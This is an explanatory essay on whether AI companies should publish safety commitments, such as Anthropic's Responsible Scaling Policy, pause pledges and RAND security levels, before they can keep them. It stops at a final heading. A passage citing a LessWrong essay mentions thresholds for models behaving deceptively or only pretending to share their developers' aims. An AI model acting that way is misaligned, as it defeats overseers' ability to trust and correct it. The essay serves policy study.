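# Publishing AI safety commitments before the capacity to honour them exists

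## What AI companies have promised and what keeping a promise takes

AI safety commitments are public promises by AI companies about how they will handle the dangers of their models. A company may promise to test a model before releasing it, to protect it from theft, to tell outsiders what the tests found, or to stop work if the model proves too dangerous. Most of these promises are voluntary. Since 2023 the leading developers have made many of them, often before they had the tests, safeguards, staff or outside auditors needed to keep them.

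People disagree about whether it was wise for AI companies to publish safety commitments before they could honour them. Some think an early promise pushes a company to build what it lacks. Others think a company should promise only what it can already deliver. Sceptics of both views say a voluntary promise does not bind a company, whenever it is made. To judge between these views, a reader needs to know what the companies promised and the fairly long list of things that must exist before anyone can keep even one such promise.

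### Kinds of promise

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will test for and limit catastrophic risks from its most capable models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The earliest example is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey to which more than 100 experts contributed, found that most frameworks deal with the same few dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act on their own.

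Frameworks usually work through if-then commitments, which are promises that if a model reaches a stated capability, stated safeguards will be in place. Bengio and colleagues give the example that if a model can meaningfully help novices make and use weapons of mass destruction, its developer will tighten security, control access to the model and monitor its use in real time.

The "if" half of such a promise is a capability threshold, the level of ability that triggers the safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets one threshold at the point where a model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. This threshold has no number attached, so somebody has to judge what "significantly help" means. AI safety frameworks in general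 have few explicit figures for acceptable risk, unlike safety rules in aviation or nuclear power.

For two years, Anthropic's if-then promises set out the "then" as AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are numbered tiers of safeguards. ASL-2 was for models with early signs of dangerous ability. ASL-3, for models that could substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, added filters against weapons questions and tighter security. Anthropic described those two tiers in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely blank, so from the beginning it was promising some safeguards that nobody had yet described. When it announced the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) recalled that it had hoped to fill in the higher tiers once it knew more about later models.

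Some AI companies made a pause pledge, a promise to stop training or releasing models if safeguards are not ready in time, and to resume only once they are. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" adequate protections are in place. OpenAI has a similar rule for models at the top tier of its framework. Anthropic's pledge included an escape clause that let the company lower its safeguards if a rival was pressing ahead without equivalent ones.

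A disclosure pledge is a promise to publish or share safety information, or to give outside testers access. For example, Anthropic has promised that every three to six months it will publish a Risk Report, which assesses the danger from its models.

### A short timeline

- July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised testing before release by their own staff and by outsiders, protection against hackers and insiders, labels on AI-generated content, and the sharing of information about risks. Eight more companies joined that September, according to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023).
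- September 2023: Anthropic published the first RSP. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months.
- May 2024: At a summit in Seoul, sixteen developers agreed to publish safety frameworks. Four more signed up later.
- 2025: Twelve companies now had frameworks. In the December edition of *Common Elements*, METR named them as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia.
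- 2025: Lawmakers began to rely on the frameworks. California's SB 53 imposed transparency requirements on them, and the European Union issued a code of practice on risk management to go with its AI Act.
- February 2026: Anthropic rewrote the RSP. The third version no longer contained the pause pledge. It introduced Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic does not treat as hard commitments.
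- September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, where "super intelligence" means AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, point out. They agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

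### What one promise needs

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that OpenAI's 2026 proposal for federal AI rules looked like a list of obligations but was "a sequence with unstated prerequisites". The same description fits AI companies' promises. For example, the promise to have strong safeguards in place if a model can significantly help a novice make a biological weapon depends on prerequisites that it doesn't state.

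The company needs a test that shows whether a model has crossed the threshold, and this is the hardest requirement to meet. Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests that the company can run quickly, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low. But passing is weak evidence that a novice using the model could produce a weapon. Wet-lab trials, in which people attempt actual laboratory work, are more convincing. But Anthropic supported a large one and found the results ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they end.

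A good test must also draw out everything a model can do. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for this, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The 2023 policy also specified a safety margin, equivalent to a sixfold scale-up, between the model under test and the danger point. Anthropic could not measure this margin with any confidence, so it relied on rough predictions. A company that can write its own tests still can't supply by itself the science needed to make them conclusive.

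Next comes a safeguard that works. Thirteen months after the first RSP, Anthropic was still building its ASL-3 protections, and it published the plan. There were to be four layers:

- limits on who can use a model with lighter safeguards
- classifiers, which are AI models that screen questions and answers as they pass
- slower monitoring of conversations afterwards
- a rapid response to jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get round a model's safeguards

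Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and reports that it did so unilaterally and at reasonable cost. This shows that a company can build such safeguards alone, at least at this level of danger. The safeguards need continued work because attackers adapt, so Anthropic declines to guarantee that they will always be good enough.

Filters do little good if someone steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because a thief can run the model without the filters. Anthropic's 2024 security plan includes requiring several people to approve any access to the weights, allowing only approved software on staff computers, planting fake weights as bait for intruders, and sweeping offices for surveillance devices. A company can do all of this on its own. But RAND, an American research institute, calls its highest security standard, meant to keep out the most capable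 governments, "currently not possible" and thinks meeting it will probably take help from national security agencies.

Keeping a commitment also takes staff and money, which are easier to list than other requirements but also easier to run short of. The first RSP required Anthropic to repeat its tests every three months, and the company found that this schedule led its teams to put the frequency of testing ahead of its quality. A company can solve some of this by hiring, though perhaps not quickly.

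Someone must also have the authority to delay a release. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide together whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, Anthropic also requires approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a say in choosing the board. Any company could create such a procedure quickly, but it is harder to use it to delay a profitable launch.

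The last item is an outside checker, which a company by definition can't provide itself and can only hire, if one exists. As late as July 2026, Anthropic wrote that there were "no well-established organizations or procedures for this sort of practice". Bengio and colleagues likewise found no standardised external audits of safety frameworks. The signers of the September 2026 accord still promised an outside auditor, and Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they have since agreed to hire one by 31 December. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund argue that a firm promise to use outside auditors would give others a reason to go into the business.

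### Kept, missed, read narrowly, rewritten

A company keeps a promise when it does what the wording requires, on time. Anthropic promised ASL-3 safeguards for models that might need them, and it put those safeguards in place in May 2025.

A company misses a promise when it leaves the promise in place but does not do what the promise requires. Some misses are trivial, such as when Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late. Other promises go entirely unmet. In late 2025, more than a year after the Seoul summit, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed six signers that had not published a framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

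A company reads a promise narrowly when it keeps the wording but acts on the least demanding interpretation the wording allows. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) named placeholder tasks for testing how well a model works on its own. Anthropic replaced them with tasks it thought were better, but did not amend the policy first. It later conceded that the text could be read as requiring an amendment.

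In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic rewrote its promise by narrowing the security half of that standard. The standard had covered all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a state, but the new text excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the weapons risk came mainly from jailbreaks, which give many people access at once.

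A company that misses a commitment may then revise it. After running tests late, Anthropic lengthened the interval between them from three months to six because, it said, rushing made the tests worse. Revisions can also strengthen a promise. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and the April 2026 version gave the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review.

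Many of these examples come from Anthropic's own admissions. A company that reviews its conduct and publishes its lapses will look worse on this scale than one that keeps quiet, and outsiders have so far checked very little for themselves.

### Unable or unwilling

A company that fails to keep a promise may have lacked the capacity or the will. It lacked capacity if the thing it promised did not exist and its own efforts could not have produced it in time. If it could have kept the promise but decided that doing so meant giving up too much, it lacked will. As a rough test, a company lacked capacity if it would have failed no matter how much it spent or how far it let its rivals pull ahead.

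Delaying a promise can help only when a company lacks the capacity to keep it. A company that can't yet measure a sixfold safety margin could wait to promise one until it can. Waiting won't help a company that is unwilling to make the necessary sacrifices, because keeping the promise will still require them later, and they may well be greater.

A company can keep an if-then commitment to pause even if it has no working safeguards, because stopping takes no new technology. It does have to be able to tell when the threshold is near and be willing to stop there. The pledge is meant for exactly that situation, so a company that has made one can't use unready safeguards as an excuse for breaking it.

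Some of Anthropic's reasons for restructuring its policy in 2026 were about capacity, such as the ambiguous tests and the security standard that no company can reach alone. Its main argument against pausing was that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may be a good reason, but it is a reason for being unwilling to pause rather than unable. Williams and Freund accept that the problem is real, and they would rather see a company admit it than leave in place a pledge it won't follow.

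Outsiders can find it very hard to tell whether a company is unable to keep a commitment or unwilling to. Under the old RSP, a finding that a model had crossed a high threshold would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to make the finding. While tests remain inconclusive, a company can decline to make such a finding without saying anything false. Anthropic reports that it has applied the stricter safeguards in doubtful cases, but another company with the same test results could have chosen not to.

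## The case for publishing first

The argument for making safety promises early dates from the autumn of 2023. Much of it comes from METR and Holden Karnofsky. METR, then called ARC Evals, was advising several organisations on safety frameworks. Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, helped METR develop the idea. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president, through whom he has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI.

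Karnofsky did not think the companies were ready. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), he gave a chance of more than 10% that AI able to transform the world would arrive within a few years, and he thought nobody could build sufficient protections in time if it did. He would have preferred a worldwide pause backed by regulation, but he did not expect to get one, so he looked for something that companies could adopt at once and that people with very different views of the danger could support.

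### Pressure inside the company

To write a safety framework, a company has to decide which model abilities its current protections couldn't handle and what it would need to build to handle them. Before that, it may have had only general principles about being careful. According to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a developer with such a policy has to get these protections working before it can go on to more capable models.

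Once the policy is public, the company faces embarrassment if it falls short. Suppose it has announced that, without strong security, training a model that can help people make biological weapons would be unsafe. If it then trains one without that security, employees, journalists and rivals can point out that it has failed by its own standard. It could have dropped a private standard without anyone noticing. Managers who want to avoid the embarrassment therefore have a reason to start work on security well before such a model exists. Anthropic calls this a forcing function, meaning a published goal that makes a company do work it would otherwise have put off.

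A published goal also helps departments work together. A filter that stops a model from answering questions about weapons, for example, needs researchers to build it, engineers to run it without slowing the product down, and sales staff to deal with customers whose harmless questions it blocks. They all have other work and may disagree about how serious the risk is. If only some of them cooperate, the filter will have gaps. A published policy endorsed by the leadership settles whether the filter matters, so staff can focus on how to build it.

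In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, delivered in November 2023, Anthropic's chief executive recalls spending 10–20% of his time on the company's policy for three months, while a co-founder spent half of theirs. He thought this showed employees that the leadership was serious. He advised other companies to write the policy into their product and research requirements, and to make staff expect that a missed safety deadline would hold up training and launches. Anthropic's security team and several others had already needed to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of finishing the ASL-3 safeguards in time. Anthropic had published the policy only six weeks earlier, so it affected hiring quickly, if Amodei's account of his own company is right. Anthropic later built those safeguards.

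Publishing a commitment also helps a company plan. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes a hypothetical company that forecasts when its models will reach a dangerous threshold, then works backwards to estimate how many people it needs on security and jailbreak resistance. The date is uncertain, but the forecast gives the company a basis for staffing this work.

One objection is that a company gets credit for a promise as soon as it publishes it, before doing any of the work. *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, a critical essay written after the summit, complained that no company had shown anything close to a responsible policy on which models it was willing to train. Anthropic, in the essayist's view, had something more like a policy on how to release them. Governments might also mistake the promises for protection and see less need to regulate. Some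 of METR's readers feared this, and in October 2023 METR amended its introduction to say that it did not intend company policies as a substitute for regulation. Karnofsky answered that politicians who want strict rules will treat the promises as a minimum, and that where politicians don't want strict rules, an industry standard that includes pausing under some conditions is a real gain.

This answer deals better with regulation than with credit. Falling short embarrasses a company only if outsiders can tell. METR recognised this and said a good policy should let outsiders verify that the company was keeping its promises. But the early frameworks mostly said that companies intended to commission outside audits later, so verification was also only promised. Karnofsky conceded in 2024 that in the long run nobody should expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large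 commercial opportunities.

### Deciding what is dangerous in advance

Before a model exists, nobody's income depends on whether it is dangerous. After a company has spent a fortune training it and has customers waiting, executives have a strong reason to decide that an ability they would once have found alarming is acceptable. If the company wrote down its threshold two years earlier, employees who want to stop have something to hold it to.

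*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a short essay on the forum LessWrong, illustrates how far opinion can drift. It imagines thresholds that somebody might have written in 2020, such as a model behaving deceptively or only pretending to share its developers' aims. It argues that models have since done or nearly done everything on the list, and that companies should now pause as if they had promised to. The example suggests that people get used to things they would earlier have called dangerous. But some behaviour that sounded alarming in 2020 may have turned out to be fairly harmless, in which case an early threshold would have stopped companies at the wrong point.

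People also find it easier to agree on a threshold while it is still far off. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is decades away can accept a promise to pause if a model can help make biological weapons, because they expect the promise to require little beyond some testing, while someone who thinks it is two years away wants the promise because they expect it to matter soon. Karnofsky hoped for a much broader coalition behind such a conditional pause than he could imagine behind an immediate one. People who agreed that some conditions would justify a pause could then argue about adding others.

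In his 2024 paper he tried to write a threshold. A model would cross it if its advice could give a person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He imagined a person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no relevant expertise. This is much more definite than Anthropic's test of whether a model can "significantly help" someone, but nobody could check it directly, because the experiment would require people to make and release weapons.

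Karnofsky therefore suggested some substitutes, beginning with the most informative and most expensive:

- People with and without the model's help attempt laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest parts of making a weapon, using a harmless stand-in for the pathogen.
- A human expert plays the part of a future AI and advises novices over a chat channel, which shows where expert advice helps most. Researchers then turn the transcripts into quicker tests.
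- The model answers questions about chemistry and biology. If it does badly, it is unlikely to be much use as an adviser on weapons.

Companies mostly ran question-and-answer tests, which are easy to run but informative only while models fail them, and Anthropic's models have since begun to pass. A company can define what counts as dangerous years in advance and still have to judge whether a particular model meets that definition while a product is waiting to be released.

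### Why vague promises seemed acceptable

Supporters of the first frameworks knew they were vague but accepted this because they did not think there was time to do better. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) contrasts AI with nuclear power, where regulators can quantify the risk because they study only accidents that could damage the reactor core. For AI-assisted weapons, there were no past incidents to count and no dangerous models to examine. Karnofsky thought that mature methods could easily take decades to arrive. A company that waited for them might have no policy when it first built a dangerous model.

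He compared the early frameworks to a "minimum viable product", the basic first version that a technology company releases to find out what is wrong with it. The companies described them similarly. OpenAI marked its framework "Beta" and called its estimates of the risk thresholds "speculative". Google DeepMind called its framework "exploratory" when it was published in 2024 and hoped to implement it fully by early 2025, so in this case the company clearly published the commitment before it had the capacity to honour it.

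Anthropic also made a precise promise that it did not know how to keep. Amodei told the summit that once a model reached ASL-3, the version released to the public must never give out information that made a chemical, biological or nuclear attack easier, even when world experts tried to extract it. He added: "This will require research breakthroughs". Anthropic saw this as an advantage. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its reply to a request from the British government, argued that a developer that must solve a safety problem before it can build a more powerful model will put its competitive energy into solving it. This strong form of the forcing-function argument works only if the problem can be solved in time and the company really would stop if it couldn't solve it.

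The companies also said that they would revise their frameworks as they learned. One objection is that a company isn't bound by a promise it can rewrite whenever it likes. Karnofsky thought critics should worry less about the rigour of the first version and more about how often a company updated it, and whether it listed its open questions and eventually resolved them. By that standard the companies had done little by December 2024, as he noted that there had been few public revisions and that many companies had no framework to revise. METR asked companies not to change their policies in a "rushed or opaque" way.

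How much the objection matters depends on what the company revises. Replacing a test that measured the wrong thing does not weaken the promise and may improve it. But a company that deletes its promise to pause because a pause has become likely has removed the part meant to restrain it. METR wanted a policy to be a "strong and reliable signal" of how a developer would react when it became too dangerous to continue. It is hard to see how a policy could be such a signal if the developer can remove the pause at any time. Publishing the revision helps a little, since anyone can compare the two texts, but the only penalty is more embarrassment. Karnofsky himself later thought that some of the early promises had been too ambitious.

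### METR's escape clause

If only careful companies promise to pause, the careless ones may overtake them. Anthropic made a similar argument when it dropped its own pledge in 2026, but METR had already raised the problem in 2023 and proposed an escape clause to deal with it.

METR set strict conditions for using the clause. The company would have to believe that its rivals' work posed an unacceptably high risk, and it must have exhausted other ways of preventing that risk, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It could then continue in some scenarios, while working with governments on immediate limits for every developer, including itself. It would keep testing as before and continue to prioritise protective work.

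METR also demanded that a company using the clause tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was doing so and that its work was no longer safe. The company would have to say that AI systems, including its own, now posed an immediate risk of catastrophe, rather than talk vaguely about the future, and answer for its decision to proceed.

One can see why METR wanted such a statement. A government that hears it from a leading company has a strong reason to act, and few chief executives would want to make it, so they would try hard to have their protections ready. In 2024 Karnofsky suggested a much simpler wording, under which a company might stop keeping its commitments if somebody who did not share them was close to building a more capable model. He pointed readers to METR for fuller language, but a company that copied only his sentence could drop its commitments without making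 the statement METR wanted.

He also hoped that the situation was some way off, because the few developers likely to build the next generation of leading models had all shown interest in if-then commitments. This soon looked less certain. In early 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said that until recently perhaps three to five companies, all American, could produce such models, and that DeepSeek had now become the first Chinese company to match them. Each additional competitor makes it more likely that a company can point to a rival that has made no such commitments.

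METR's clause is also weak because it relies on the company knowing that its models have become dangerous. METR admitted that nobody could be sure of building tests that gave early warning without constant false alarms, and a company with ambiguous results never has to use the clause.

### Did rivals copy Anthropic?

METR hoped the benefits would spread beyond the first company to publish. It expected more than one developer to have a reasonably strong policy within a few months. Outsiders would then compare and criticise the policies, and the companies would learn by carrying them out. Regulators could eventually draw on the tested practices and hire the people who had run them. Amodei called Anthropic's policy a "prototype" for regulation and spoke of a "race to the top", in which companies compete to have better safeguards.

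By 2025 he thought much of this had happened. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that "within a few months" of Anthropic's publication "the other companies all followed suit".

The dates support part of this claim. Anthropic published its policy on 19 September 2023. OpenAI published its framework three months later, on 18 December, the date of Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023). Google DeepMind followed in the first half of 2024. But a year after Anthropic's policy, Karnofsky still counted only these three companies as having relatively detailed frameworks. AISafety.info's *What are Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)?* dates the frameworks of Microsoft, Meta and Amazon to 2025. So "all" is wrong, at least if "a few months" has its usual meaning. Anthropic's more recent version of the claim, which names only OpenAI and Google DeepMind, is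 more accurate.

Even for those two, Anthropic's example was not the only influence. On 4 September 2023, two weeks before Anthropic published, the UK government (2023) already planned for its November summit to discuss how AI companies could put measures against risk into practice. That same month the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked the leading companies to set out their safety policies. According to the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), the request covered nine areas, the first of which was "responsible capability scaling". In *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, the government explained this as deciding in advance which risks to monitor and at what level of danger to slow down or pause.

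The companies published their answers by 27 October. OpenAI (2023) called its answer an update for the summit and described a framework that it was still developing. It published the framework less than two months later. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) presented the framework as progress on commitments from the summits. OpenAI could therefore well have published something similar around then even if Anthropic had published nothing. The idea was in circulation anyway. Amodei credited it to the Alignment Research Center, which METR grew out of. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, later credited METR, the researcher Paul Christiano, Karnofsky and the UK government.

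The summits are a better explanation than Anthropic's example for why later companies published their safety commitments. The developers that signed up at Seoul promised to publish by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon published theirs in 2025, more than a year after Anthropic's. Anthropic probably made the task easier by giving them a finished document to look at, but governments asked for the documents and got the companies to agree on a date.

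This weakens the claim that rivals copy one another voluntarily more than it weakens the case for publishing early, because the British government was asking for policies before anyone knew how to carry them out. It acknowledged that best practices for safety did not yet exist at the frontier of AI. Yet according to the chair's summary of one discussion, in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), company policies were needed "in months, not years", and were only a baseline for regulation.

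Lawmakers did borrow from the frameworks, and roughly when the idea's supporters had hoped. In September 2024, Karnofsky imagined that regulation based on tested if-then commitments might be possible in about two years. By February 2026, Anthropic could cite New York's RAISE Act and the Californian and European rules, all of which had begun to require leading developers to write and publish frameworks for catastrophic risk. These laws fell somewhat short of Karnofsky's hope that companies would find out which safeguards were practical and lawmakers would then require them, because a duty to publish a framework can leave a company to choose its own safeguards.

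## The case for promising only what can be delivered

Karnofsky grew more doubtful about very ambitious promises after helping Anthropic try to keep some. He started advising the company on its Responsible Scaling Policy about a year after the company adopted it, and in January 2025 he joined the staff to work mainly on the policy. A month later he was pressing for a different design, and he led the work on the version that Anthropic published in February 2026. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), an essay that gives his own views and not the company's, he still argues that a public goal can make a company do work it would otherwise put off. But he now thinks this works best when the goal is "ambitious but achievable". As a comparison, he says he runs five kilometres faster when he tries to beat his own record than when he tries to beat the world record.

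### Where the old goals came from

The people who designed the first policies asked which protections would keep the risk low if a model gained a certain ability, and they made those protections the goal. If foreign governments would want to steal the model, for example, the company had to be able to keep them out. The designers did not first work out whether a company could provide such protections in the time it was likely to have.

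Karnofsky gives several reasons for having gone along with this. He assumed that the companies knew better than he did what they could achieve, and would object to anything they couldn't. He also thought some things that looked impossible might turn out to be possible. He believed no company could keep the strongest governments from stealing its weights if very powerful AI arrived soon, but he wanted people to agree that this level of security was desirable, start working on it, and "figure something out" later. He did not expect readers to treat the policy as a set of unconditional promises that Anthropic would find very hard to revise.

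His assumption that companies would object seems to have been wrong, at least about security. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied to Karnofsky's essay that he had repeatedly told Anthropic employees that they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers. He says they answered that the company was on track to do so. This is one critic's memory of private conversations. He also says the promise misled people outside Anthropic. When he warned them that China would steal any really powerful model, some answered that it couldn't, because Anthropic had committed to preventing that. If he is right, a promise that a company can't keep may do harm well before the company breaks it, because other people make plans that depend on it.

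Karnofsky's use of the word "achievable" reflects his view that safety policies should deliver the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain". He says he doesn't value business goals for their own sake. He worries that very burdensome measures with modest benefits take up the time of the employees who care most about safety and turn everyone else against safety work. He also thinks partial improvements are worth having. Someone who believes that anything short of extremely strong protection will end in disaster has much less reason to accept this trade-off.

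### Preparing for ASL-4

ASL-4 was the tier above the safeguards that Anthropic activated in May 2025. The old policy described it only vaguely, but people generally took the higher tiers to mean that Anthropic must protect its model weights from state-backed hackers, and perhaps make its filters hold up against them too. The company would need these protections once its models crossed a higher threshold for weapons or could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that its models would reach that point within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then unless the company paused development, potentially for years, or offered its models only in very limited settings.

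The work on ASL-3 had given many departments urgent, definite tasks. When Anthropic turned to ASL-4, he writes, that urgency was gone because the goals were "daunting and abstract". Staff could either gamble on long shots that would probably waste a lot of effort, or improve security gradually and hope that regulation or slow technical progress would spare them from having to meet the standard soon. A company would presumably make gradual improvements without any published standard, so the ASL-4 goal was not much of a forcing function.

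Karnofsky also expects employees who find a requirement unreasonable to look for ways to satisfy its wording without serving its purpose. He doesn't describe anyone doing this with ASL-4, so for that tier it is a prediction. He reports that staff disagreed about what ASL-3 security required. One reading was achievable but not very ambitious, and the other was ambitious but couldn't reasonably be achieved. A company in that position will be tempted to choose the easier reading.

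Karnofsky's most serious complaint is about the effect on risk assessment. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have meant a pause or a drastic slowdown. He expected this to damage Anthropic badly and do the public little good, since rivals would carry on. He therefore felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the dangerous abilities, or that the safeguards were on track to be strong enough, though he does not think Anthropic actually made unreasonable calls. When a reader suggested that the pressure showed a failure of governance, Karnofsky answered that it was psychological, like the reluctance to admit a mistake, and that executives had not imposed it.

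In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee who thinks the original approach distorted both incentives and judgement. He and Karnofsky both work for the company and favour the change, and outsiders can't check whether the pressure altered any decision. But an employee who only wanted to make Anthropic look good would be unlikely to volunteer that its risk assessors had a motive to play down the risk. Karnofsky's assurance doesn't settle the matter, because when the evidence is unclear, a biased judgement can seem reasonable even to the person making it.

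His remedy was to separate the assessment from the penalty. A Risk Report has to describe how dangerous the company's models are, but no particular finding requires the company to stop. He thinks this will make it easier for the people who write the reports to be honest.

### RAND's security levels

To support his claim that some of the old goals were out of reach, Karnofsky cites RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report that RAND thanks him for helping with. Its researchers interviewed more than 30 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. They listed 38 ways of stealing a model's weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees and military takeover, and defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop.

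| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Standard commercial security products, multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Weights only on servers, security reviews by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees | Tightly restricted access to weights, two independent layers of security |
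| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Limits on outgoing data built into the hardware, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network cut off from the outside world, hardware and software from extremely reliable sources only, eight independent layers |

Of RAND's top two security levels, SL4 guards against operations that the leading states can run more than a hundred times a year, and SL5 guards against the handful they care about most. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 unattainable because products already on the market could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Companies would first have to develop some of the equipment. RAND deliberately left out any measure that needed novel research, so the obstacles were mostly engineering, cost and time.

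The experts disagreed widely about the top levels. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder the most capable states. So a company that calls a security goal unachievable is relying on a judgement that some specialists would dispute.

RAND's verdict also supports only part of Karnofsky's argument. Williams and Freund equate Anthropic's old ASL-4 security standard with SL4, which RAND did not call impossible. RAND warned that SL4 would require much bigger sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the levels below. A company willing to fall behind its rivals could perhaps have reached it. Karnofsky's objection to that part of the promise is therefore mainly that keeping it would have required too much sacrifice, which is a question of willingness more than capacity.

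More recent work suggests that SL5 is getting closer. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit whose contributors include senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, wants AI companies to be in a position by 2028 or 2029 to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), is designed for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Companies would keep the weights in sealed enclaves on a network with no outside connections, and physically limit how much data can leave each enclave. Staff would have to carry larger amounts of data on encrypted storage devices, which might make it infeasible to train a model across several sites.

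The draft by Thiergart and colleagues leaves open whether a private company can vet its employees well enough without the government's help, and whether anyone can reliably detect when an attacker has tampered with training data. AI chips lack some of the security features that SL5 requires, and chipmakers take years to develop such features.

By August 2026 RAND had become more optimistic about one part of the problem. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that companies can use proven technologies to build SL5 facilities for running models that are already trained. The facilities would have limited connections, fixed software and tightly restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They would not suit a company that serves millions of customers over the internet. Protecting the weights would also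 not be enough to protect a company's technical lead, because some of its methods can leak in a brief conversation, as RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out.

These assessments complicate the advice to promise only what is achievable, because what a company can achieve in 2029 depends on what it starts in 2026. A company that promises nothing about SL5 until it looks feasible will have missed the time to order chips and design buildings. It can avoid this by promising the early steps, which are feasible now. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap does some of this by setting a goal of starting "moonshot" research projects on security. Other steps may be beyond any company, and IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, which draws on the 2024 RAND report, proposes a national effort.

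### The grey zone

Karnofsky's case against promising to pause also depends on what companies can prove. In what he calls the "grey zone", a company can't make a good argument that the risk from its models is low, but can't convince most people that it is high either. Anthropic, which calls this the "zone of ambiguity", was in that position over biological weapons. Karnofsky wrote that more than nine months after activating its ASL-3 safeguards, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

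Karnofsky once imagined that a model would cross a single threshold, that the company would notice in time to prevent serious harm, and that the evidence would by then be strong enough to persuade governments. METR's escape clause relied on a similar assumption, since it depended on a company announcing that its own work had become dangerous. Karnofsky now expects a long period in which models may be dangerous but companies cannot yet prove it to anyone.

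He thinks that if a company paused during that time, governments would take it for a false alarm, and rivals would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit. He also thinks the leader in a race can most credibly propose a draw, so a company that stops and falls behind may lose influence. He can imagine circumstances in which stopping alone would be right, but they depend on the politics and evidence of the moment, and he has very little confidence that he could define them in advance.

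The LessWrong commenter aysja drew the opposite lesson in a reply to Karnofsky's essay. If nobody can measure the risk well, aysja argued, then no company can know whether it is acting safely, and this is a poor reason to remove the limits on what it may do. Much of this disagreement is about whether a company must show that its model is safe or critics must show that it is dangerous. Doubt is a reason to stop in the first case and to continue in the second. Karnofsky says that politicians have little appetite for treating AI as dangerous until someone proves it safe. That may well be true, but it isn't evidence about how dangerous the models are.

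When Anthropic announced the change, Chris Painter of METR raised a related worry in remarks that Mowshowitz quotes. He said that without fixed thresholds, danger could slowly increase without any single moment that sets off alarms, which he called "frog-boiling". But a threshold can provide such a moment only if tests show when a model has crossed it, which Anthropic's tests did not do.

### Three ways to treat a pledge that no longer fits

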